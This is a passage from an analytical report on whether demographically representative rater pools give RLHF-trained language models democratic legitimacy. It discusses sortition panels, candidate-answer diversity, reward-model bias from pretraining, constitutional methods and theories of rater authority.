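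A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, written for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is more cautious. Its abstract calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". It adds tests of other weighting formulas, other panel sizes and a second preference dataset, but lists no random panel. The panel gave the best result on PRISM, while reweighting was more competitive where using only a panel's data meant discarding a lot of better material.

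This makes it less likely that the panel's large lead on PRISM came from demographics. The two methods have the same demographic target on any dataset, so a change in how they compare must come from something else, such as the quantity and quality of the data each uses. So a developer can't assume that a quota panel will help with its own data, and would have to test one.

Such a test is affordable at this scale, since each of these models trained on a single graphics processor. A developer could draw ten panels with quotas and ten without, train a model on each in the same way, and see whether the scores of the two sets overlap. It could then ask people from several groups who had not supplied training data to compare the models. That would show how much a panel's composition matters, which groups it affects, and whether improvements for one group make the model worse for another.

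### Scores and a say in the decision

Even a perfectly controlled experiment of this kind would address only the complaint about the content of a model's answers. If a model trained on comparisons from 145 of a developer's own employees had also beaten the full-pool model 61.8% of the time, the public would still have had no more say than before. A developer could probably score even higher by training the model directly on the text of the constitution, without raters.

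Sana and colleagues acknowledge that "demographic representativeness is not a complete notion of democratic legitimacy" and that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Better proxies would make the model fit the public more closely, but they would not answer the complaint about procedure. Even the panel's members have very little part in the decision. They gave their ratings in late 2023, before the lottery drew them from the file to represent American adults. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they did not meet, hear evidence or decide anything together.

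## What designers still decide when the raters are representative

In the sortition experiment, the researchers, not the 145 panellists, chose the population the panel represented, the characteristics used to set its quotas, the language model trained on its ratings and the questions used to test that model. A developer with a rater pool that perfectly matched the population would still have to make these choices and several others.

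| Decision | What the developer settles | Could different raters change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Whom the pool should mirror | No, because it comes before recruitment |
| Demographic categories | Which characteristics get quotas | No, for the same reason |
| Prompts | Which requests the raters see | Partly, if raters write their own |
| Candidate responses | Which answers they choose among | Hardly, unless raters also write answers |
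| Question wording | What counts as a better answer | No |
| Exclusion of raters | Whose ratings to discard | No, though the rules affect some groups more than others |
| Aggregation | How to combine the ratings | No |
| Starting model | Which model learns from them | No, though more ratings can weaken its influence |
| Use of the result | Whether to release the trained model | No |

Designers' choice of population can reverse a majority, leaving out a demographic category can hide a skew, and the aggregation rule can turn a four-to-one split into near-unanimity. Designers' other decisions can matter as much.

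### Prompts and discarded raters

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of such choices. Most of the researchers work at Meta, which develops the Llama models. They built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

Raters wrote the opening prompt in some conversations, and the researchers supplied it in others. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write 1,146 prompts and told it to avoid politics, misinformation, human rights, civil rights, physical health and several other sensitive subjects. Few of the questions behind the charge of imposed values could therefore enter the dataset unless a rater raised them. The researchers did encourage this by asking raters to talk about something important to them, such as religion, family or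 politics. But changing the makeup of the pool would not have added abortion to the supplied prompts.

Developers also decide whose ratings to discard. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. One kind of check, which almost anyone would accept, paired a request with one relevant answer and three absurd ones. For example, when the request was for a school science essay, the absurd answers were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke.

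A more debatable check required raters to explain some of their choices in English, whatever language they were working in. Auditors then graded the explanations as high, medium or low quality. A Brazilian can have a firm preference between two Portuguese answers and still explain it badly in English. The researchers acknowledge that requiring English may have made it harder to recruit people with less education, and they gave up their plan to balance the dataset on education. Raters over 55 also had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Quotas can restore the number of older Italians in a pool, but only with those who get through the same software and checks.

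### Answers that no rater could choose

A rater can choose only among the answers on her screen. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. When all four responses shown are secular, a religious rater picks the kindest, which may be the one an atheist would pick. Secular replies then win every comparison, even if 60% of the pool would have preferred a religious one.

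Zhang and colleagues ran a survey, separate from the dataset, to find out how far models' answers differ from what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries, 15,000 in all. The samples were nationally representative on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was Llama's standard answer. The researchers selected the other three by hand from answers that Llama was instructed to write, one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them.

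For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running, international World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which give more weight to reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

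A choice at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a choice at the opposite end 0. Each participant's position on each dimension was their average score. Positions centred on the balanced answers and varied widely within every country, but differed little between countries. The researchers suspect that countries looked alike because the prompts were about everyday matters, whereas the World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God and abortion. The same 15,000 people might have divided along national lines if the prompts had been different.

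The researchers then collected answers to the same prompts from 21 models from 2024 and early 2025, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of human preference scores were above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

That figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case where a participant chose Llama's standard answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, and Indians, who chose it least, 35%. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, a typical American had only about three choices left on each, and averages of three choices vary widely even among people who think alike. When the researchers restored the standard answers, scores shifted towards self-expression, though a substantial share of people in every country still fell on the survival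 side.

The share of candidate sets that contain a real choice is a more useful figure for rater pools. Developers usually produce candidates by temperature sampling, in which a model generates each answer independently. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of words is. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Zhang and colleagues say that such answers were absent in 60–80% of cases, but their averages imply 85% for traditional answers and 70% for survival-oriented ones. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more varied wording does not necessarily express more varied values.

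If each answer has a probability $p$ of being traditional, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^4$$

A result of 15% means $p$ is about 4%. At that rate, a developer who wanted 90% of sets to include a traditional answer would have to show each rater nearly 60 answers at a time. Recruiting more traditional raters would not raise $p$.

### Training with a unanimous pool

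Zhang and colleagues next tested whether training could pick up values that the candidate answers rarely expressed. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and replaced its raters with GPT-4o, which chose the answer that best fitted a given value, such as the most traditional one. In effect, every rater wanted the same thing. No demographic quota could produce a more one-sided pool, so if training failed, the pool's makeup could not be the reason.

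They trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on these choices. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model or the original expressed the value more strongly. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect. These are the results for the smaller model trained with DPO.

| Value that GPT-4o favoured | Candidates drawn independently from one model | PRISM's original candidates, from 21 models | Negatively correlated candidates, from one model |
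|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

In preference training, a model learns from the differences between the answers in a set. When all four answers to a grieving user are secular, GPT-4o picks the most traditional one based on trivial differences or, in a tie, at random. These comparisons don't push the model in a consistent direction. Using 21 models in PRISM helped only a little, because the models mostly leaned the same way.

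Negatively correlated sampling, the method behind the last column, makes a kind of answer less likely to appear again once the set contains it. Zhang and colleagues achieved this by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The model generates each answer as a continuation of the earlier ones, so the instruction makes a different kind of answer more likely. With independent sampling, the model generates each answer without access to the others, so its most likely kind of answer keeps coming up.

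The instruction named none of the four values, but the average share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. The researchers compared four ways of learning from the choices: putting examples in the prompt, imitating the chosen answers, DPO and GRPO. They tested each method with two model sizes and four values, and negatively correlated candidates beat PRISM's original ones in 31 of the 32 tests.

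The researchers used GPT-4o both to choose the answers and to judge the results. Its labels matched their own about 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Using the same judge twice is reasonable here because they were testing whether training could transmit a preference at all. They consider their positive result weaker than their negative one because they tested the new method on only two dimensions of value.

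The method gives raters better options, but the developer still has a lot of control over those options. The developer writes the instruction, and a language model determines what counts as diverse values. On the fossil-fuel request, it might produce four essays that differ in their concern for jobs, fairness, nature and future generations, but leave out the unqualified case for more drilling that a coal miner would have chosen. Even on the values the researchers tested, 40% of sets still had no traditional answer. The mix of candidate answers can also change which one has the highest Borda count.

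Raters could help decide which answers are compared by writing some themselves. In a preliminary study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe the answer they wanted when none of the options met their expectations. A developer could add such answers to the sets that other raters see. The makeup of the pool would then affect which answers are offered as well as which are chosen.

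### Values from the starting model

A reward model usually begins as a language model, which the developer adjusts to produce scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the language model's leanings remain after training on raters' preferences.

The researchers posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the scores that a reward model gave to many one-word answers. Several of them had noticed in earlier work that two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked different words highest. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

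To measure such differences, the researchers used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". The researchers tried 54 versions of the question on ten leading reward models. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

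When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, was between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference was easier to see at the top of the rankings, where the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

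These ten reward models also differed in other ways. Three of the four Gemma-based ones had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed much the same.

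They also varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, and they estimate that mitigating it took about 100,000 or more. The source of the data made little difference. But a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, leaned even further towards communion and still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another pair of reward models, based on Gemma and Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Other researchers had trained that pair with a method that deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

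The leanings were present in the language models before anyone trained a reward model on them. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues adapted DPO's formula for the reward that would turn one model into the other. They gave each word the score

$$\frac{p+q}{2} \times (\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that Gemma gives the word and $q$ is the probability that Llama gives it. A positive score means that Llama favours the word more than Gemma does. The first factor keeps the score near zero for words that neither model would use, which could otherwise have enormous ratios. Asked for the greatest thing ever, the small Llama and Gemma models differed most in Llama's favour on "Freedom". "Love" was at the other end, next to a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated this for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom"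 scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

A developer's starting model can therefore affect both the reward model's scores and, through the penalty β, the finished language model. Raters can counter its effect on the scores only with enough judgements, and strict quotas reduce the number available. The lottery-drawn panel from PRISM supplied 5,737 comparisons, far fewer than the number that narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama. Developers who discard surplus raters to match a census may improve the sample but increase the starting model's influence on the outcome. Community Alignment passes the 100,000 mark, but two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and it is unclear how far a correction in one language carries over to another.

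The experiments tested single-word answers, and the models that the researchers trained had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. "Love" and "freedom" are not opposing positions on any public question, and the researchers did not test whether language models trained with the two kinds of reward model would give different advice on a question such as assisted dying. Still, two reward models that learned from the same people ended up with different leanings, so a difference in raters could not have been the cause.

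### Written principles and AI judges

Some developers replace raters' judgements with written principles that a language model applies. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a principle from a list to choose between two answers, and its choice replaces a rater's. When a developer trains a model's values this way, the demographics of the rater pool have no effect on those values.

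*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes AI feedback as a popular and cheaper source of preference data, but does not estimate what share of value training it accounts for. A published list of principles doesn't show this either, since a developer can have either human raters or a language model apply it. The share limits what a representative pool can do. If people supply a tenth of the judgements on contested questions and a language model supplies the rest, a ten-point correction to the human ratings moves the combined data by one point. An advocate of demographic matching would need the developer to disclose this share before the advocate could claim much for the pool.

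Principles also leave many decisions open. Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges. In their example, a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate asks for advice. Three sensible principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety. A public consultation might endorse all three unanimously, but the best answer would still depend on which one takes priority.

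To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project on public input. They had GPT-4o decide which of two answers better followed each principle, or choose neither. The pairs came from two datasets of human judgements, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favoured neither answer, and when they favoured neither, they gave a rater no guidance.

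When the principles agreed on which answer was better, human raters still preferred the other one overall in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The datasets' creators had not given raters this list of principles, and the supposed consensus was GPT-4o's interpretation of it. The figures therefore measure how often raters disagreed with GPT-4o, and some of the mistakes may have been GPT-4o's.

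The researchers also ranked the principles in each set of judgements by which tended to win when two conflicted. In PKU-SafeRLHF, raters judged which answer was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. About 26% of pairs of principles changed order between the overall and helpfulness rankings, and about 32% between the overall and safety rankings. A developer can therefore change which values appear to matter most by asking a different question about the same answers.

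AI judges rank principles differently from human raters. In the HH-RLHF dataset, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet put about 35% and 37% of pairs of principles in the opposite order, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 53%, about what a random ranking would produce. All three are old models, and newer ones may be closer to human raters or further away. But even if the public writes the principles, any model that applies them must resolve conflicts between them, and the developer chooses that model.

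Ordinary RLHF may also fail to pass on raters' priorities. Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, and these differed from the dataset's raters on which principle took priority in 14% and 21% of pairs. The language models they then trained with those reward models differed on 71% and 44%, almost the same as before training. But they measured this by having the language models judge pairs of answers, and a model can change how it writes without changing how it judges, so the result doesn't show that the models' own answers ignored the raters' priorities.

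### The value of a partial remedy

After training, the developer still decides whether to use the result. It can reject the model, retrain it with a different penalty or add further training that overrides the raters. Some power of this kind is hard to avoid. Zhang and colleagues want models to learn a much wider range of preferences, but they do not recommend steering models towards any and all of them. Most people would probably agree that a model shouldn't help to persecute a minority even if a majority of raters liked the idea. But the raters don't set that limit, even when their demographics match the census.

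An advocate can reply that representative raters are worth having even as a partial remedy, because unrepresentative raters add their own error to whatever the developer's other choices cause. The Community Alignment paper similarly describes the ability to represent diverse preferences as "an important intermediate step".

The reply is stronger when a developer improves several things together, such as the rater sample and the variety of candidate answers. Suppose some raters always choose a traditional answer when they see one, and the rest never do. A better sample raises the first group's share of the pool from 50% to 80%. If 15% of candidate sets include a traditional answer, such answers win 7.5% of the time before the change and 12% after, a gain of 4.5 points. If 60% of sets include one, they win 30% of the time before and 48% after, a gain of 18 points, which is four times as large.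 Varied candidates also do little good if nobody in the pool wants the less common ones.

A developer that hasn't yet varied its candidate answers should probably do that first, because asking a model for varied answers costs very little, while recruiting people to fill quotas is slow and expensive. It could then test two starting models on the same ratings before paying for a larger or better-matched pool.

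Using representative raters is a partial remedy that can do harm if people mistake it for a complete one. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which a process creates a false sense of ethical compliance. If a developer advertised its census-matched raters but disclosed nothing about its prompts, candidate responses or starting model, it could gain trust for decisions the raters never made. Publishing those choices along with the pool's demographics would let outsiders check them, and would cost much less than recruiting the pool.

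## Whether a representative pool has authority over designers

Suppose that a developer recruits a pool that matches the population, asks it a contested question and then ignores the answer. Whether the developer has wronged anyone depends on what the raters' judgements were for. Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgement can play, and calls them the extension, evidence and authority models. ("Model" here means a way of understanding the rater's job, not a language model.)

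On the extension model, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. On the evidence model, a rater's judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something, either about a matter of fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. On the authority model, the judgement gives the designers a reason to act even if it doesn't change their minds. For example, a passer-by who tells a driver that a bridge is unsafe gives her evidence, but a police officer who closes the bridge gives her a reason to stay off it even if she is sure it would hold.

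### What each model requires of a pool

Coyne argues that the choice of model should settle how a developer recruits raters, words their instructions, checks their work and combines their answers.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about community standards | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | People likely to judge as the designers would | People who know the subject | A sample of the community, or people who know its views well | A random or representative selection of the public |
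| Typical question | Which answer best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to say this? |
| Quality check | Agreement with the designers' labels, or among raters | Agreement among raters | Neither, because disagreement is part of the finding | Neither, because raters are not tracking a standard |
| Aggregation | A single verdict is usually enough | A single verdict is usually enough | The share of raters giving each answer | Depends on what is fair to those who disagree |

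Under the extension model, a demographically matched pool has no advantage. The best raters judge as the designers would, and Coyne expects a pool chosen on that basis to lean towards people who resemble the designers. A rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, which the designers are free to correct. Coyne treats InstructGPT as an example of this model because its researchers screened candidate raters for agreement with their own labels. The better objection to InstructGPT is therefore that its designers used the extension model for some questions that were not theirs to settle, not that its raters failed to mirror the public.

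Raters' judgments are good evidence about facts only if the raters have some relevant knowledge. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, shows how a large group can make up for its members' modest knowledge. If 101 raters judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more such raters makes it less accurate. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters rarely judge independently, and that a panel made up only of experts could use the same theorem. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, so people who want a vote on moral questions because they doubt that such questions have correct answers cannot easily rely on it.

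A varied pool can still help establish facts, because people in different positions notice different harms. Coyne observes that this justifies making the pool diverse but not matching it to census proportions. Proportions matter when the developer wants to know what a community thinks, because the pool then works like an opinion poll, and they matter even more on the authority model.

If a developer recruits a census-matched pool to speak for the public and then drops raters who disagree with the developer's own labels, the pool loses the independence that gave it a claim to authority. Vague instructions cause a related problem. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne thinks a rater who reads this won't know whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own view. Raters will guess differently, and all their ratings go into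 one dataset.

### One question under each model

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked people how a chatbot should answer the question "would universal basic income help the us economy?" (A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whatever they earn.) As an invented example, suppose a census-matched pool of 100 raters chooses among three answers. Forty-five prefer an answer arguing that it would help, 25 prefer one arguing that it would not, and 30 prefer an account of both sides. The 70 who prefer a verdict all rank the two-sided account second.

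Under the extension model, if the developer's policy is to give both sides, 70 of the 100 raters are wrong. The developer would explain the policy again, replace the raters who still disagreed, and train the language model to give both sides, as it would with any other pool.

On the evidence model, the usefulness of the votes depends on what the developer wants to know. If it wants to learn about the economics, it should ask people who have studied trials of basic income, because the 45 votes for "yes" are weak evidence on that question. If it wants to learn what the public expects from a chatbot, the 45–25–30 split answers its question. It may still decide to have the chatbot give both sides, perhaps because it worries about swaying an election, just as a government can read a poll and decide against the majority's preference.

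On the authority model, the developer has to do what the pool decided, so someone must determine what the pool decided. "Yes" has the most first choices, but the two-sided account wins head-to-head against both "yes" (55 to 45) and "no" (75 to 25). The pool's authority means little until someone fixes the rule for counting, and a developer that picks the rule after seeing the votes can choose whether "yes" or the two-sided account wins.

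Premise 5 of the argument for demographic matching is that the target population has settled a question when a matched pool determines the answer. Only the authority model supports this. A developer that treats ratings as evidence still makes the decision itself, even if it learns a great deal about the public and follows its wishes closely.

Coyne reserves authority for political controversies. A developer may settle matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because the product belongs to the developer and affects its reputation. Questions about medication dosage require evidence about facts, and questions about offensive song lyrics require evidence about community standards. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a language model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. A panel could reasonably decide whether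 the chatbot should discuss the election, but it would be strange to let the panel decide who won, because that is a matter of fact.

### What selection by lot can justify

Coyne accepts that a lone rater has no authority over a developer just because she is a rater. A group might, Coyne suggests, if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to its having authority. The argument needs some further assumptions, and can be set out as follows:

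1. A group of citizens chosen by lot can make decisions that bind the population it comes from.
2. A representative rater pool is enough like such a group.
3. The developer has agreed to follow the pool's judgements.
4. The question is one that a majority may settle.
5. Therefore, the pool's judgement binds the developer, and people who disagree with it have a reason to accept the result.

Political philosophers have defended the first premise. In *Against Elections* (2014), Alexander Guerrero argues that voters know too little about what politicians do to hold them to account, so powerful interests can capture elected officials. He proposes legislatures chosen by lottery, each responsible for a single area of policy. Members would hear from experts and consult the public before voting. Choosing legislators by lottery would prevent anyone from gaining influence over them by funding their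 campaigns, and it would give every citizen the same chance of serving.

Hélène Landemore also defends assemblies chosen by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that an equal chance of taking part makes an assembly democratic, but that it also needs authorisation from the wider public to be legitimate. That authorisation could come from a referendum on whether to have such an assembly.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that when a jury acquits a man, a neighbour who is certain of his guilt still may not punish him. He says this is because a trial does better than chance at finding the truth, and does so in a way that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Fairness alone would not be enough, because a coin toss is also fair. Coyne cites Estlund to suggest that a panel's judgements could count both as evidence and as an exercise of authority.

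The second premise is much weaker, because an ordinary rater pool lacks most of what these accounts depend on. Quotas correct the pool's proportions, but people who never joined the recruiter's panel still have no chance of being selected. Raters also hear no experts or opposing arguments. Few would think that a verdict should send someone to prison if twelve people with the right demographics had each glanced at the case file at home and voted guilty.

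A developer could fix much of this by drawing raters from a population register, briefing them and letting them debate before they rated anything. The pool would then resemble a citizens' assembly and have a considerably better claim to authority. It would also be slower and produce fewer ratings, and it would still lack the public authorisation that Landemore requires, because no electorate has voted to let a company's panel decide how chatbots discuss basic income.

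### Delegation at arm's length

One objection to the third premise is that the developer appoints the raters, writes their instructions and can discard their work, so they seem to be its employees rather than an authority over it. Coyne replies that institutions often create bodies that can decide against them. A government can set up an independent agency and not interfere in its decisions, and a developer could treat the raters the same way once it has designed the rating process.

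The British government, for example, sets the Bank of England's inflation target and appoints some members of the committee that sets interest rates, but since 1998 the committee has normally been free to choose a rate that ministers dislike. Meta similarly funds an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, and has committed to following the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board's broader policy recommendations are advisory.

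So raters can have authority over a developer even if the developer appointed them. Whether they do depends on whether the developer can ignore a result it dislikes without breaking a commitment. To commit itself, a developer could publish the questions, the counting rule and any grounds for a veto before the raters start, and ask an outside body to hold the ratings. Coyne admits that developers seldom consent explicitly to raters' authority. A hiring contract that lets the developer use or discard ratings as it pleases is evidence against that authority.

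A developer's commitment to follow the pool's judgments can give the pool authority over the developer, but it can't by itself give people outside the pool a reason to accept the result. If a shopkeeper promises to let a panel of customers choose what music she plays, she is bound by their choice, but her other customers aren't, because they made no promise.

### What a user who loses the vote can say

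Steingrüber and Baum approach the problem from the user's side. They distinguish authority, which involves telling people what to do, from coercion, which restricts what they can do. A shopping assistant that refuses to order meat restricts its user without giving a command. They therefore consider coercion the more pressing worry, and trace it to whoever chose the assistant's rules.

Whether an assistant's refusal to buy meat is coercive depends on the user's alternatives. A user who can easily buy the meat herself, or use another assistant, is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. But if the assistant has become the standard way to shop and is very hard to avoid, the refusal does restrict her. OpenAI's Model Spec allows some choice within a single product. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which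 they can. A person who dislikes a two-sided answer about basic income can usually ask for a one-sided essay, but users cannot make the model drop its safety limits.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that anyone who thinks democratic control is needed to prevent illegitimate coercion has to show four things: that the rules of an AI system can coerce people, that this coercion is unjustified, that a democratic process can justify it, and that rule by experts cannot solve the problem. They find difficulties with each claim. The second, for example, is in tension with the reason for wanting a vote. People turn to democracy because they are unsure which moral views are correct, but to make this claim they must be confident that coercion is wrong.

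They also describe a bootstrapping problem. A rule that every rater's judgement counts equally is itself a moral position, and someone who thinks religious scholars should settle religious questions may reasonably reject it. If a vote is needed to justify the rule, that vote also needs a rule about whose judgement counts. Another difficulty is that people who disagree deeply may agree only on very general principles. Somebody then has to add detail before the principles can guide a model, which again raises the concern that they are imposing their own values.

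Experts might justify their choices with a rule that Steingrüber and Baum discuss, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose designers are 60% confident that a chatbot should give both sides on basic income, in which case giving a verdict is a small wrong, scored as 1. They are 40% confident that it should say what the evidence supports, in which case withholding a verdict is a serious wrong, scored as 3. The expected wrong is 0.6 for giving a verdict and 1.2 for giving both sides, so under this rule the chatbot should give a verdict. But the designers supplied these numbers themselves, so a user who distrusts their moral judgement has little reason to trust the result.

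In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourced moral judgements, RLHF and Constitutional AI give people neither good evidence that a controversial answer is right nor a good political reason to accept it. Steingrüber and Baum reply that Schuster and Kilov misunderstand what these methods are for. RLHF is a technique for putting values into a model, and it works the same way whether experts or the public chose the values.

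That reply is correct about RLHF in general. A developer could hold a national vote on how chatbots should treat political questions, then use RLHF with carefully instructed raters to carry out the result. But the proposal to recruit a matched pool includes no such vote. The raters' clicks are supposed to be both the public's decision and the means of training, so Schuster and Kilov's objection still applies.

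Johannes Himmelreich questions whether such decisions need public participation at all. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that calls for participation rest on a weak demand for legitimacy, and that participation duplicates existing institutions, uses a lot of resources and can create moral problems of its own. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative bodies that make and enforce collective decisions. His argument is persuasive for a benefits agency's chatbot, because the agency already answers to ministers and courts. It is less helpful for the basic-income question, since many people would object to a government department deciding how a commercial chatbot discusses government policy.

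### Rights as limits on a majority

The fourth premise, that a majority may settle the question, sometimes fails. Suppose 90 of 100 representative raters want a chatbot to help landlords identify and turn away tenants of an unpopular religion. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, which protect a person even when overriding them would please most people. On his view, the 90 votes give the developer no reason to comply, however representative the pool is.

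A defender of the authority model can accept this. Coyne says an authority's discretion need not be unlimited, and a jury that can convict a defendant cannot order his torture. The harder problem is who sets the limits. Jeremy Waldron, a critic of letting courts overturn legislation, argues that citizens disagree about rights as much as about anything else, so removing a question from the vote just gives it to a smaller group. For instance, people on both sides of a dispute over hate speech claim that rights support them.

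If the developer draws up the list of protected rights, it keeps control over some of the most sensitive questions. It could reduce that control by using limits it did not write, such as anti-discrimination law and human rights treaties. These cover the landlord's case quite well but give little guidance on how a chatbot should present an argument for or against basic income. Rights therefore rule out some uses of a majority's power but leave most of the contested questions in this report open.

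Real raters do not always hold the views that critics of majorities fear. In one prompt from the CoVal data, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants negatively rated the idea that the model should comply as long as its advice stayed within the law. But a different crowd could have rated it positively, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that crowd-written criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

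### Responsibility laundering

When a pool has real authority, the developer can fairly say that it did not make the decision alone. Coyne warns that a developer may also say this when it isn't true. In responsibility laundering, a developer advertises that experts or representatives of the public decided how a model behaves, but keeps most control. If the model causes harm, part of the blame appears to fall on people who had little power to prevent it.

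A developer can use accurate statistics to make a representative pool seem to have authority it lacks. For example, a developer might put 100 contested questions to the pool and find that the majority agrees with its existing policy on 80 of them. If it keeps its policy on the other 20, it can truthfully announce that its model follows the public on 80% of contested questions, although the pool changed nothing. The better measure of authority is how often the developer changes its policy when the pool disagrees, which in this case is never.

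Outsiders can calculate that figure only if the developer publishes its original position, the pool's judgement and the final rule for each question. Publishing the reasons for each override would also help, since some overrides are justified. For example, a developer could openly defend ignoring the vote for religious discrimination by landlords.

Coyne also sees a danger in sincerely handing over responsibility. If the raters decide and the developer merely obeys, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for the harm, which Coyne counts as a reason to prefer the extension model in some cases. The danger seems manageable, because a developer that delegates still chooses to release the model and earns money from it. Similarly, a government remains answerable for setting up an independent agency and leaving it in place.

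### Letting the public propose the rules

Raters choose among answers that somebody else has prepared, but in 2023 Collective Constitutional AI asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran it on Polis, a website where people write short statements and mark each other's with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the organisers turned into a constitution of 75 clauses.

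The organisers edited heavily to get from 1,127 statements to 75 clauses. They filtered out statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible. They then removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and reworded the rest as instructions for choosing between two answers. Participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, so hardly anyone can have judged more than a small part of the list.

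The organisers also selected for agreement across groups. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and found two in this case. One way to measure this agreement is to multiply together the shares of each group that support a statement. Suppose one group has 60% of the participants and the other has 40%. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 62% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 60% support in both groups has slightly less support overall but scores 0.36.

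This protects a minority from clauses it strongly dislikes. It also tends to remove the divisive questions behind the charge of imposed values. The resulting constitution is a good record of what Americans of different outlooks could accept, but it gives less guidance on what a chatbot should do when they can't agree. Steingrüber and Baum's worry about general principles applies here, and the language model that applies the clauses has to fill the gaps.

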